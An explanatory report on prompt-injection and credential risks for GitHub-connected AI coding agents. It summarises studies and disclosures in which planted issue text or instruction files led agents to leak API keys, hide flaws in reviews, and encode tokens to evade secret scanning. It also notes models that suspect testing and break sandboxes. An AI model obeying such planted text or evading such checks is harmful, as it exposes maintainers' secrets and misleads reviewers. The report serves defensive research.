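A developer can undo this protection by putting a real GitHub token in the environment's settings. Anthropic passes that token into the VM unchanged, where any command can read it, and so can anyone else who uses the environment. A developer might do this to fix a script that reads `GITHUB_TOKEN` directly and uses it outside the proxy, since the script otherwise gets only the placeholder and fails. Some might also try it to make `gh pr` work, but that won't help, because the proxy rejects GraphQL requests whichever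 token they carry.

Network secrets don't solve this problem either, because Anthropic never adds them to GitHub requests. A script that needs GitHub has to send its requests in a form the GitHub proxy can handle.

A token can also enter the environment through the conversation. In its tutorial, NVIDIA first stores the developer's token with OpenShell, which should keep it outside the sandbox. But when Claude Code asks how to log in, a developer following the tutorial pastes the token into the chat. The model then has the real token and can write it to a file or include it in a command. The tutorial uses a classic token with the `repo` scope, which gives access to every repository the developer can access. OpenShell's network policy can still block a push from inside the sandbox, but it can't stop someone who copies the token from using it elsewhere. The tutorial's closing notes mention OpenShell's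 automatic method as an alternative to pasting.

### Self-hosted machines

When a company runs cloud sessions on its own servers, the sessions don't use Anthropic's GitHub proxy unless the company turns it on. The company supplies the credentials instead, and according to Anthropic, the agent can use any GitHub credential that the session can read. If an engineer once ran `gh auth login` on the server and the session can read the saved token, the agent has that engineer's access, even if someone else started the session.

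Anthropic recommends creating a short-lived token with limited permissions for each session and destroying the container afterwards. The agent can still read this token, but a thief has less time to use it and can reach fewer repositories. If several sessions share one container, one session may be able to find another's token.

The machine may hold other secrets that an attacker could use. Programs on a cloud server can get the server's own cloud credentials from the provider's metadata address, so Anthropic advises companies to block sessions from reaching it. When sessions run on a fixed group of servers, each server also stores a secret that lets it collect waiting sessions. Code in any session can read this secret, and an attacker who copied it could register their own machine to receive other people's sessions. Anthropic's alternative is to keep the secret on a separate server that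 never runs users' code and give each new machine a single-use permit.

A company can turn on Anthropic's Git proxy for its own servers, so that sessions no longer need Git credentials on the machine. The proxy works only with repositories on `github.com` and requires each runner process to handle one session at a time. It uses the stored OAuth token of the person who started the session, or the organisation's installation token for a bot's session.

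Anthropic warns that even with this proxy on, the agent can reach GitHub directly if the session can read a broad GitHub token left on the server. The proxy's setup deletes the global Git configuration of the user that runs the sessions, including any login stored there, but it doesn't remove a token in an environment variable. If a company installs `gh` with its own token, that tool's requests also bypass the proxy.

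Cursor, another company that sells coding agents, also handles credentials differently on machines it hosts and machines its customers run. In the forum thread *Cursor Cloud Self Hosted*, a customer whose virtual machines clone repositories with a read-only key notes that the agent seems to try to use that key for its commits, and asks how it could use a token from the session instead. According to the reply, agents on Cursor's own machines push with a token from its GitHub App, while self-hosted agents use whatever Git credentials are already on the machine, not a token from the person who started the session. Since the read-only key doesn't allow pushing, the customer would have to put a credential with write access on the machines, and the agents could then use it for every repository it gives access to.

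## How can text in a repository take control of the agent?

An agent has to read text that other people wrote and act on some of it. If a bug report lists steps for reproducing a fault, the developer wants the agent to follow them. But a stranger could add a step, such as posting the contents of a settings file in a comment. That step may look much like the others to the model.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

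Websites have a similar problem with databases. If a site pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. The usual fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models receive the developer's request and the stranger's issue in one sequence, without that separation.

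The agent's software can put labels around the issue to mark it as untrusted. But the labels are text too, and only the model's training makes it treat the text inside them differently. Some maintainers add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore injection attempts. Wang and colleagues found that many vulnerable workflows relied on this, and they don't count it as a defence because the model processes the warning and the attacker's text together. A stricter rule to ignore every instruction in an issue would stop the agent from following the steps that reproduce the bug.

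### Who can write what the agent reads

The table lists the main entry points on a public repository.

| Entry point | Who can write it | How it reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issue titles and descriptions | Anyone with a GitHub account | A workflow copies them into the prompt, or the agent opens the issue |
| Pull request titles and descriptions | Anyone who can open a pull request | A workflow copies them into the prompt, or the agent opens the pull request |
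| Comments | Anyone with a GitHub account, unless maintainers restrict them | A workflow copies them into the prompt, or the agent reads the discussion |
| Branch names and commit messages | The author of the pull request | A workflow includes them in the details of the event |
| Code comments and documentation | The author of the pull request, or any contributor whose earlier changes a maintainer merged | The agent reads the files |
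| Test output | The author of the test, the tested code or a dependency | The agent runs the tests or reads a log |
| Dependencies | The people who publish the package | The agent reads the package's documentation and error messages |
| Instruction files | A contributor whose change a maintainer merged, or sometimes the author of an unmerged pull request | The agent's software loads them as guidance |

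Issue titles and descriptions were the most common route in the workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed as exploitable, but a few cases involved branch names or commit messages. A contributor usually prepares a pull request in a fork, their own copy of the repository, where they can choose the branch name. If a workflow copies GitHub's whole record of an event into the prompt, it can include several of these fields, even if the maintainer only wanted the title.

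Test output can carry instructions because whoever writes a test also chooses its error message. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tried this on a pipeline agent that repairs failing tests. They ran their attacks in real, temporary GitHub repositories. They wrote a test whose error message listed supposed deployment steps. The workflow passed the log to Claude with an instruction to carry out any deployment steps the log contained. Claude wrote the missing code, then moved a release tag, the label that marks a published version, to a commit that nobody had reviewed.

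The attack worked in every run from the repository owner's account. The workflow never started from an outsider's fork because GitHub doesn't fill in a field that the workflow checks, so an attacker would need permission to push to the repository.

### Why instruction files carry more authority

Isbarov and colleagues distinguish two levels of trust. The agent receives issue and pull request descriptions at the user level, as part of the task, and instruction files at the operator level, as guidance from whoever runs the project. Anthropic's GitHub action for Claude Code, for example, directs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, and Codex searches the project's folders for AGENTS.md.

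Projects need a file like this, because an agent that felt free to disregard the owner's conventions wouldn't be much use. But in the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues tested, the software loaded whatever file was in the folder without checking who had written it. An outsider could therefore supply the guidance for the review of their own pull request:

1. The outsider adds an instruction file to a branch in their fork and opens a pull request.
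2. The pull request starts the review workflow.
3. The workflow's checkout step downloads the project with the proposed changes already applied, including the new instruction file.
4. The agent's software loads that file as the owner's guidance, before the model looks at the rest of the pull request.

Nobody has merged anything at this point.

In one test, Isbarov and colleagues used a pull request to propose a security module that compared secret values in an unsafe way. An attacker could work out the secret by timing the comparisons. The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file with instructions for Claude, the reviewer, not to comment on comparisons in security code because a separate team reviewed them. Claude followed the instructions and left the flaw out of its review. When the researchers removed the file, Claude reported it.

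The effect of the trust level is clearest when the same request appears in different places. A request to reveal the workflow's Gemini key failed in every run when the researchers put it in the pull request description, but succeeded in every run when they put it in GEMINI.md. The boundary between the levels also depends on the agent's setup. On Hugging Face, another site that hosts code, Claude leaked a token even when the request was in the description. The researchers suspect that the agent there doesn't separate the two levels, but they didn't examine its internals.

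GitHub's usual protection against malicious pull requests is to withhold the repository's secrets from workflows started from a fork under the `pull_request` event. The `pull_request_target` event provides those secrets, so a maintainer who wants automatic reviews of outside contributions may choose it. Isbarov and colleagues had to switch Google's workflow to this event before an attack could steal a Gemini key. Withholding secrets doesn't stop an attacker who only wants to mislead the reviewer, because that attack doesn't need them.

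These experiments used pipeline agents. If a developer starts a cloud session from the main branch, an outsider's instruction file will be there only if someone has already merged it. The developer could lose this protection by starting the session on the outsider's branch, perhaps to help finish a half-working pull request.

### Steering the tools or steering the answer

The Codex issue labeler from the first section has two weak points, which Wang and colleagues call Prompt-to-Agent and Prompt-to-Script. In the first, an attacker steers the agent's tools; in the second, an attacker shapes an answer that a later script treats as safe.

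An attacker who steers the agent can use only the tools it has. If the agent can read files and add labels but can't run commands, even a convincing issue won't make it run one. Maintainers can therefore reduce this risk by removing tools.

Removing a model's tools doesn't help when a script acts on the model's answer. Most of the exploitable workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed followed this Prompt-to-Script pattern. The component they found most often, `actions/ai-inference`, only sends a prompt to a model and returns text, but the script that receives the text can change the repository.

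The script could accept only labels from a fixed list, which would stop an attacker from passing it a command or an invented label. But it couldn't check whether the label is right, so an attacker could make the model label a serious security bug "question", and maintainers might then leave it for weeks.

A misleading code review has a similar effect, except that a person may be the one who trusts it. Isbarov and colleagues found that removing the agent's ability to merge changes stopped it from merging a flawed pull request by itself. Its review was just as misleading, though, so a maintainer who relied on it could merge the flaw by hand.

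Wang and colleagues also suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions. The model still reads those words, so the maintainer also needs to limit the agent's tools and check its output.

### Comment and Control

In *Comment and Control*, published in April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan describes an attack that worked against three products and needs no server outside GitHub. The attacker writes instructions for the agent in an issue or pull request, and the agent puts the stolen credentials in a comment or commit, where the attacker can read them. Guan started with Claude, then tested the other two products with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

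| Product | What started the run | Entry point | Credentials exposed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A new pull request | The pull request's title | An Anthropic API key and the workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN | Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, blocked one command, updated its documentation and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Activity on an issue | The issue's title and comments | A Gemini API key | Google accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
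| GitHub Copilot Agent | A developer assigned it an issue | Hidden text in the issue | Four credentials, including GitHub and Copilot tokens | GitHub closed the report, reopened it after Guan sent more evidence, and paid $500 |

Claude's workflow pasted the pull request title into the prompt unchanged and put no limits on the agent's tools. Claude listed the environment variables of the running programs and included the API keys in its review as a "security finding". The workflow then posted the review as a comment. An API key lets a program use a company's models at the key owner's expense.

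Anthropic responded by blocking the command Claude had used to list them. Guan points out that an agent can read the same information from system files, so he recommends allowing only the tools a task needs instead of banning dangerous commands one by one. Anthropic told him that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection."

The Copilot attack is the closest of the three to a cloud session, because a developer started the run. Guan put his instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub keeps in the issue but doesn't show on the page. The developer saw an ordinary debugging request and assigned the issue to Copilot.

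GitHub had three further protections, and Guan got past all of them. GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the commands that Copilot ran, but a command could still read the environments of other programs on the machine. GitHub also scanned the changes for credentials before Copilot pushed them, but the agent had encoded the output so it no longer looked like a token. The firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub, so the agent could push the file there. GitHub called the exposed environment variables a known limitation of its design and told Guan it was looking for ways to restrict them further.

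Guan's demonstrations don't mean that a stranger can steal keys from every repository that uses these products. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks, so the Claude attack works only on a repository that has changed this default. The Gemini attack, which uses an issue, doesn't depend on a fork.

Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Guan told her that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. Without a notice, they might not know to update. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a related weakness in the more widely used Claude Code GitHub Action, which could expose workflow secrets when it processed untrusted text such as an issue.

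### Three coding agents at Black Hat

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented further attacks at Black Hat USA, a security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he stole secrets from Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories, with the agents in their default configurations. Each attack targeted a pipeline agent and only required the attacker to open an issue.

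Meged's findings concern the software around the model as much as the model itself. Adversa AI, another security company, describes a check in Claude Code that looked for dangerous commands before they ran. The check ignored anything inside single quotation marks, so an attacker could hide part of a `git push` command there and make the command run a program. Anthropic patched the flaw three times, and Meged bypassed each patch. In Gemini CLI, a setting that appeared to restrict the agent's tools had no effect when the agent ran. Google gave this flaw the maximum severity rating of 10.

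The Codex attack carried a stranger's instructions from one agent run to the next. The workflow ran Codex twice in the same folder. In the first run, the attacker's issue led Codex to write an AGENTS.md file, which the attacker couldn't have added directly. The second run loaded this file as guidance from the project's owner, so the attacker's text moved from the user level to the operator level.

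The instructions were still there for the second run because both runs shared a folder that the first could change. A fresh clone would not have contained the file unless Codex had also committed it to the branch being cloned. If a maintainer had merged such a commit, later sessions could have loaded the instructions too.

All three vendors have released fixes, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. This time Anthropic assigned a CVE to its flaw. The fixes may not protect a team that copied an old workflow into its own repository, where a similar configuration may still be in use.

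### Filtering hidden text

GitHub filters HTML comments out of Copilot's input, which would block the hidden text in Guan's attack. The filter also gives the person assigning the issue a better chance of noticing a malicious instruction, because the agent receives only text that the person could have read.

Visible instructions still get through, and a busy developer could easily miss one sentence about printing the environment variables in a long bug report.

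An attacker could also use invisible characters to hide instructions in a file, so that people could review it without seeing them. Isbarov and colleagues cite a 2025 attack in which the researcher Karliner did this in the rule files of coding assistants on developers' own machines. GitHub describes its filter as applying to user input, such as issues and comments, so it may not clean the files in a clone.

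### Limiting who can start the agent

Only people with write access to a repository can start Copilot cloud agent there. This didn't stop Guan, because a developer with write access assigned the malicious issue to the agent. The access check applied to that developer, not to the issue's author, who wrote the instructions. GitHub also hides outsiders' comments from Copilot, but that helps only with text added later in the discussion.

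Pipeline agents often lack even the first check. Isbarov and colleagues tested a workflow for Cline, another coding agent, that started whenever anyone mentioned `@cline` in an issue comment. They disguised their request as a routine diagnostic, and the agent replied with a list of the owner's private repositories. The agent used GPT-4o mini, an older, smaller model. The workflows that used Claude and Gemini didn't reveal the list.

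The check on who can start an agent can also be flawed or missing. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of Claude Code's GitHub action verified that a human account had triggered it, but another mode didn't. An attacker could use that gap to start workflows with untrusted text, including the one that sorted issues in Anthropic's own Claude Code repository. Google's reusable component for Gemini originally had no default check on who could start it, and Wang and colleagues found that this made one of Google's official example workflows vulnerable. Google has since fixed it.

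Maintainers can require approval before GitHub runs a workflow for an outside contributor. If they withhold approval, the agent never starts and the attack fails. But approval does not limit what the agent does once it runs, and approving runs takes up the time that automatic review was supposed to save.

A rule that makes the agent ignore everyone outside the project avoids this work, but outside contributors then get no automated review. The rule also doesn't remove a malicious instruction file that a maintainer has already merged.

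### Loading instruction files only from the trusted branch

A safer workflow would load instruction files from the main branch and treat the versions in a pull request as ordinary changes to review. An outsider could still propose a new CLAUDE.md, but the agent wouldn't use it as instructions when reviewing that pull request.

Isbarov and colleagues tested a blunter version that deleted every Markdown file (a text file whose name ends in `.md`) before the agent started. This stopped the attacks that relied on CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. But it also prevented the agent from reviewing documentation, and it didn't stop attacks that used misleading text in the pull request description.

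A list of forbidden files can quickly go out of date, because the vendor decides which files the agent loads and an update can add new ones without any change to the repository. A filter that looks only for `.md` files would also miss the TOML settings files from which Gemini CLI loads custom commands, and the Python and TypeScript tools that Claude Code's action supports. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test these as routes for an attack.

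Trusting the main branch also means trusting every change merged into it. If a contributor gets a harmful line into AGENTS.md in January, the agent will still load it in June. In the Codex attack, the agent created the file after the workflow had started, so a check on the original pull request would have found nothing wrong. To prevent that attack, the software would have to reload the trusted version before the second run.

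### Training models to resist

Training can help a model refuse suspicious requests wherever they appear. Most of the models that Isbarov and colleagues tested refused the requests to leak information or skew a review when they appeared in an issue or pull request description. Requests in instruction files were harder to resist. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of instruction-file attack, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both. The researchers tried only two attacks of this kind on each model, so they don't treat the results as a trend.

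They argue that once the software has loaded an instruction file from a fork, the model can't tell it apart from one the owner wrote. The two models that resisted may have judged what the file said rather than who wrote it. A request to print an access token looks suspicious whoever makes it, but an instruction to skip one directory because another team reviews it could be normal, and the model may have no way to check.

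Some attacks contain no instruction that the model would have reason to refuse. Isbarov and colleagues filled a pull request description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters to draw out a very long response. Every model they tried this on kept working. The attacker needed only a GitHub account, and each pull request cost the repository's owner about $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7.

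## How often do these attacks succeed, and what stops them?

Published success rates for prompt injection range from a fraction of 1% to 100%, mainly because researchers measure different things. Some attack a real workflow with prompts they have already refined, while others average over thousands of attempts, most of which fail. A maintainer who wants to know whether an agent can safely read GitHub issues from strangers needs to check what each figure measures.

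### Eleven attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built their framework, GitInject, to test pipeline agents under real conditions. Each run has five steps:

1. GitInject creates a public repository and adds the workflow, some source files and any secrets the workflow needs.
2. It places the attacker's text in a pull request, an issue or a file.
3. It triggers the event, and GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any other project.
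4. It waits for the workflow to finish and collects the logs.
5. It checks whether the attack worked, then deletes the repository.

For most attacks, success meant a visible result on GitHub, such as a token in a comment. A misleading review leaves no such evidence, because the attack succeeds when the agent fails to mention a flaw. A language model judged these reviews, and the researchers checked every verdict themselves.

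Researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack suited every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, with five runs for each model. In 15 of the 23, the attack succeeded against at least one model. Attempts to steal credentials worked in 5 of 10 combinations, and attempts to mislead a reviewer worked in 5 of 6. The attack that runs up the owner's bill worked in all four workflows where they tried it. Each of the four agents was vulnerable to at least one attack.

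The next table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model. It leaves out the billing attack and the tests on Cline.

| Model | Attacks in pull request or issue text | Attacks in instruction files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
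| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

In the researchers' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked as safe as Opus 4.7 when the attack came from pull request or issue text, but less safe when it came from an instruction file.

To check whether the results depended on the attacks' exact wording, the researchers had another model rewrite two of the attacks ten ways each and ran each version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All ten versions of both attacks worked when placed in CLAUDE.md, and none worked when placed in the pull request description.

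They also tried these two attacks on Hugging Face and on GitLab, another site that hosts code. The CLAUDE.md versions succeeded in all five runs on both sites. The study's only mixed result was on Hugging Face, where a pull request description misled the reviewer in one of five runs.

### What five failures can show

An attack that fails five times in a row may still work fairly often. If its true success rate is 43%, each run has a 57% chance of failing, and the chance that all five fail is 0.57⁵, or about 6%.

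Isbarov and colleagues express this uncertainty with a 95% Wilson score interval, a standard range for a rate estimated from a few trials. If an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper end of the range is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), which is 43.4% for five runs. An attack that succeeds in all five runs could have a true success rate as low as 56.6%. The researchers would need about 380 failures in a row to bring the upper end down to 1%.

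In each set of five runs on GitHub, the attacks either all succeeded or all failed. If many of the attacks had worked about 43% of the time, some sets would have had mixed results, so most of the true rates are probably close to 0% or 100%. This applies only to the attacks tested, and a different attack might still work on Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4.

### What simulated tests missed

Many earlier tests used simulators, which return made-up results when an agent calls a tool. Isbarov and colleagues ran three simulators on 69 cases and compared the predictions with what happened in live workflows, where 14 attacks succeeded and 55 failed.

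| Simulator | Successful attacks it missed | Failed attacks it counted as successes | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu have the higher agreement because they predicted that every attack would fail, which was usually right.

The simulators missed attacks that depend on what a real runner contains. If an agent obeys a request to print the stored checkout token, a simulator has no token to return, so it records the attack as failed. On a real runner, the agent finds the token and posts it. The simulators also raised false alarms, because a simulator may let the agent read a token from an environment variable or send data to an outside server, while the real sandbox removed the variable and blocked the connection.

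Nobody designed these simulators for build pipelines, and a simulator with a more realistic runner would probably do better. A team testing its own agent needs to use the real sandbox and credentials, preferably in a throwaway repository.

### Defences and their cost in useful work

The researchers repeated nine of the attacks with various defences in place. They left out two attacks that start from issues, because the defences they tested apply to pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a gap in the tests or checking a security fix, to see whether each defence interfered with legitimate reviews.

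| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| No stored checkout token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Fewer tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Markdown files deleted before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| No automatic review for outsiders | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| No permission to merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Cheap measures combined: no stored token, fewer tools, Markdown deleted | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
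| Full set: the cheap measures and no automatic review for outsiders | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

One line in the workflow stops actions/checkout from storing its token. This setting stopped three thefts of GitHub tokens without interfering with useful work, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses actions/checkout, with or without an agent. It didn't protect the Google API key, which the agent could read from another running program. Restricting the agent's shell commands stopped that theft as well, but one of the ordinary tasks needed the shell.

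Neither measure prevents a misleading review, since the agent can leave something out without running a command. Deleting Markdown files stops the instruction-file attacks, but a misleading pull request description and the very long description that runs up the bill still worked after all three measures.

The zero in the last row is weak evidence for the full set of measures. All nine attacks came from outsiders, and the full set blocks reviews of outsiders' pull requests, so it was bound to stop them. The other scores aren't general rates either, because the researchers chose nine attacks that worked. For example, "2 of 9" doesn't mean that 22% of all attacks get past the low-effort measures.

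### How many workflows leave an opening

GitInject covers a handful of workflows in detail, while Wang and colleagues searched 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Their tool analyzes each workflow without running it. It traces text that an outsider can write, such as an issue title, to an agent's prompt or, through the model's answer, to a later script. It then discards any route that an outsider can't trigger.

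The tool found a route in 881 workflows, but in 362 of these an access check kept outsiders from using it. It flagged the other 519. The researchers confirmed by hand that 496 of those were exploitable, which is 3.7% of the workflows they searched.

The researchers didn't attack these repositories, so a model might still ignore the text. But their tool also misses some vulnerabilities. They found 13 real ones when they checked 400 alerts that only other tools had raised.

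The risk differs greatly between the reusable components that maintainers use to build workflows. Of the 795 workflows in the sample that used `actions/ai-inference`, 393 (about half) were confirmed cases, compared with 13 of the 5,212 (0.25%) that used Anthropic's action for Claude Code.

Part of the difference may come from access control. Claude Code's action is one of the 21 components, out of 1,033, that restrict who can start them, while `actions/ai-inference` has no such restriction. The two components also do different jobs, so access control can't explain the whole gap. Of the 362 workflows with an effective check, 335 used one built into the component and 56 used one the maintainer had added (some had both). A safe default in a popular component can therefore protect many projects whose maintainers never think about prompt injection.

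Fixes have been slow. Other people had already reported 153 of the 496 cases, but nobody had fixed them. Of the 343 new ones, the researchers prioritized 187 in repositories that looked active. They reported 85 of these and received 26 replies, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24. The other 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a vulnerability.

### A public competition

Text from a stranger that reaches an agent causes harm only if the model follows the instructions in it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition that tested whether models would follow such instructions. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against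 13 models.

In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the participant wrote one piece of text for it to read. In the coding scenarios, this text could be a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. For example, the agent might put a back door in the code and report only that it had fixed the bug.

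About 3% of the attempts succeeded across all models, and 2.5% did in the coding scenarios alone. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed sometimes, and Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results.

Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, while a stranger who opens an issue usually has to guess. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off their protective filters and tested most of the models without the reasoning step that can precede an answer. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks, but the rates average over participants of very different skill, so an expert could do better.

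Successful attacks often worked on more than one model. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes to the wording, this template worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

### Developers' own figures

Developers have released stronger models since the competition, and they publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For the older Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, against which attackers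 succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

That benchmark isn't specific to coding. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives separate figures for coding agents. The testers made 200 attempts on each scenario with adaptive attacks, which change in response to what has already failed. The attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8.

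Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but it also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Cheaper models, which some maintainers choose to keep pipeline costs down, have improved too. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed both instruction files in GitInject, but Pogorelec (2026) reports progress in Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

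Attack success rates for the same model can vary widely by setting. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, the first attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against attacks typed into the chat and higher rates against attacks that came through tools and outside content, which is how an issue normally reaches a coding agent.

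A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

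### Five hundred attempts

A low success rate offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the attacker has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. With Opus 5's first-attempt rate of 0.2%, the chance over 500 attempts would still be 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. Imagine 100 repositories, one with an agent that always obeys the attacker and 99 with agents that never do. An attempt on a randomly chosen repository has a 1% chance of success. Making 500 attempts on that same repository doesn't raise the chance, because every attempt has the same result as the first.

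Published results for repeated attempts fall between these two cases. The table compares them with the results expected if each attempt were independent. The Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier Gray Swan test that used especially strong attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. They therefore can't be compared directly with the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

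| Model | First-attempt rate | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The simple calculation overstates the attacker's chances in every row, and the error grows with the number of attempts. The reworded attacks in GitInject show the same pattern on a small scale, because either all ten versions worked or none did.

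An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can also succeed more often than calculated. In the competition, successes against several models began to rise faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a method that worked. An attempt that reuses such a method on the next repository is much more likely to succeed than the average attempt.

This is also why a long run of failed attacks proves less than it seems to. After 6,000 attempts failed in an open challenge, Willison (2026) wrote that the result "provides no guarantees" against somebody with a more sophisticated approach. The Wilson formula gives an upper limit of 0.06% on the success rate, but that limit applies only to further attempts of the same kind.

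Maintainers would probably notice 500 malicious issues in one repository and block the account. They are less likely to notice one issue in each of 500 repositories, and the attacker may need only one of those issues to work.

### Which results apply to cloud sessions

GitInject's instruction-file results apply to cloud sessions that a developer starts on an outsider's branch, but its defences work less well there. Removing the stored checkout token doesn't help a session behind a credential proxy, which has no such token. A pipeline agent lost one review task in five when its commands were restricted, and a coding agent would lose far more because it needs the shell to run tests. A rule to ignore outsiders doesn't help when a developer gives the agent an outsider's issue, as in Guan's attack on Copilot.

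The competition and the system cards are more useful here than the workflow counts because they measure how a model reacts to hostile text, and the same model may run in a pipeline or a cloud session. The surrounding product can also affect how often attacks succeed, since it may add filters or give the agent more tools than it had in the test.

Attacks are harder to repeat against a cloud session than against some pipeline agents. A stranger can start those agents repeatedly by opening issues, but usually has to wait for a developer to point a cloud session at an issue. A cloud session with Auto-fix on is more exposed because it responds to new comments as they arrive.

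Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, describes a test that comes closer to this situation. Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University made 696 malicious versions of six issues from two real Python projects. The test covers the case where a developer asks an agent such as Codex or Claude Code to fix an issue, and the agent reads the description, the comments and any linked pages or documents before it acts. Vaughan reports that 79% of attacks targeting AGENTS.md succeeded.

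That rate is far higher than the system-card rates for coding agents quoted above. One possible reason is that asking an agent to fix an issue effectively tells it to do what the issue describes, so a malicious step looks like part of the job. The agents Vaughan names often run on the developer's own computer, but an issue would reach a cloud session in much the same way. None of these studies tested attacks on a complete cloud session with its proxy, filters and network limits in place, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed when a developer gives such a session a stranger's issue.

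## What can an attacker do with write access?

An agent needs write access to push a fix, but that access can also let it publish a release, merge another person's pull request or mark a failed test as passed. An attacker who steers the agent gets the same powers and can use some of them to reach secrets that the agent never held.

### What "write" includes

According to GitHub, a GitHub App needs the Contents permission to use Git, and also the Workflows permission to edit files in `.github/workflows`. Typo, a company whose app opens pull requests with automatic fixes, says Contents covers commits, branches, releases and merges. An app that can push a branch can therefore usually publish a release too.

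An administrator can limit these powers with rulesets, which are lists of restrictions on branches, tags or pushes. The last column of the table is based mainly on GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*.

| Power | Permission | What an attacker could do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to a branch | Contents | Add unreviewed code | Restrict who can update the branch, or require a pull request |
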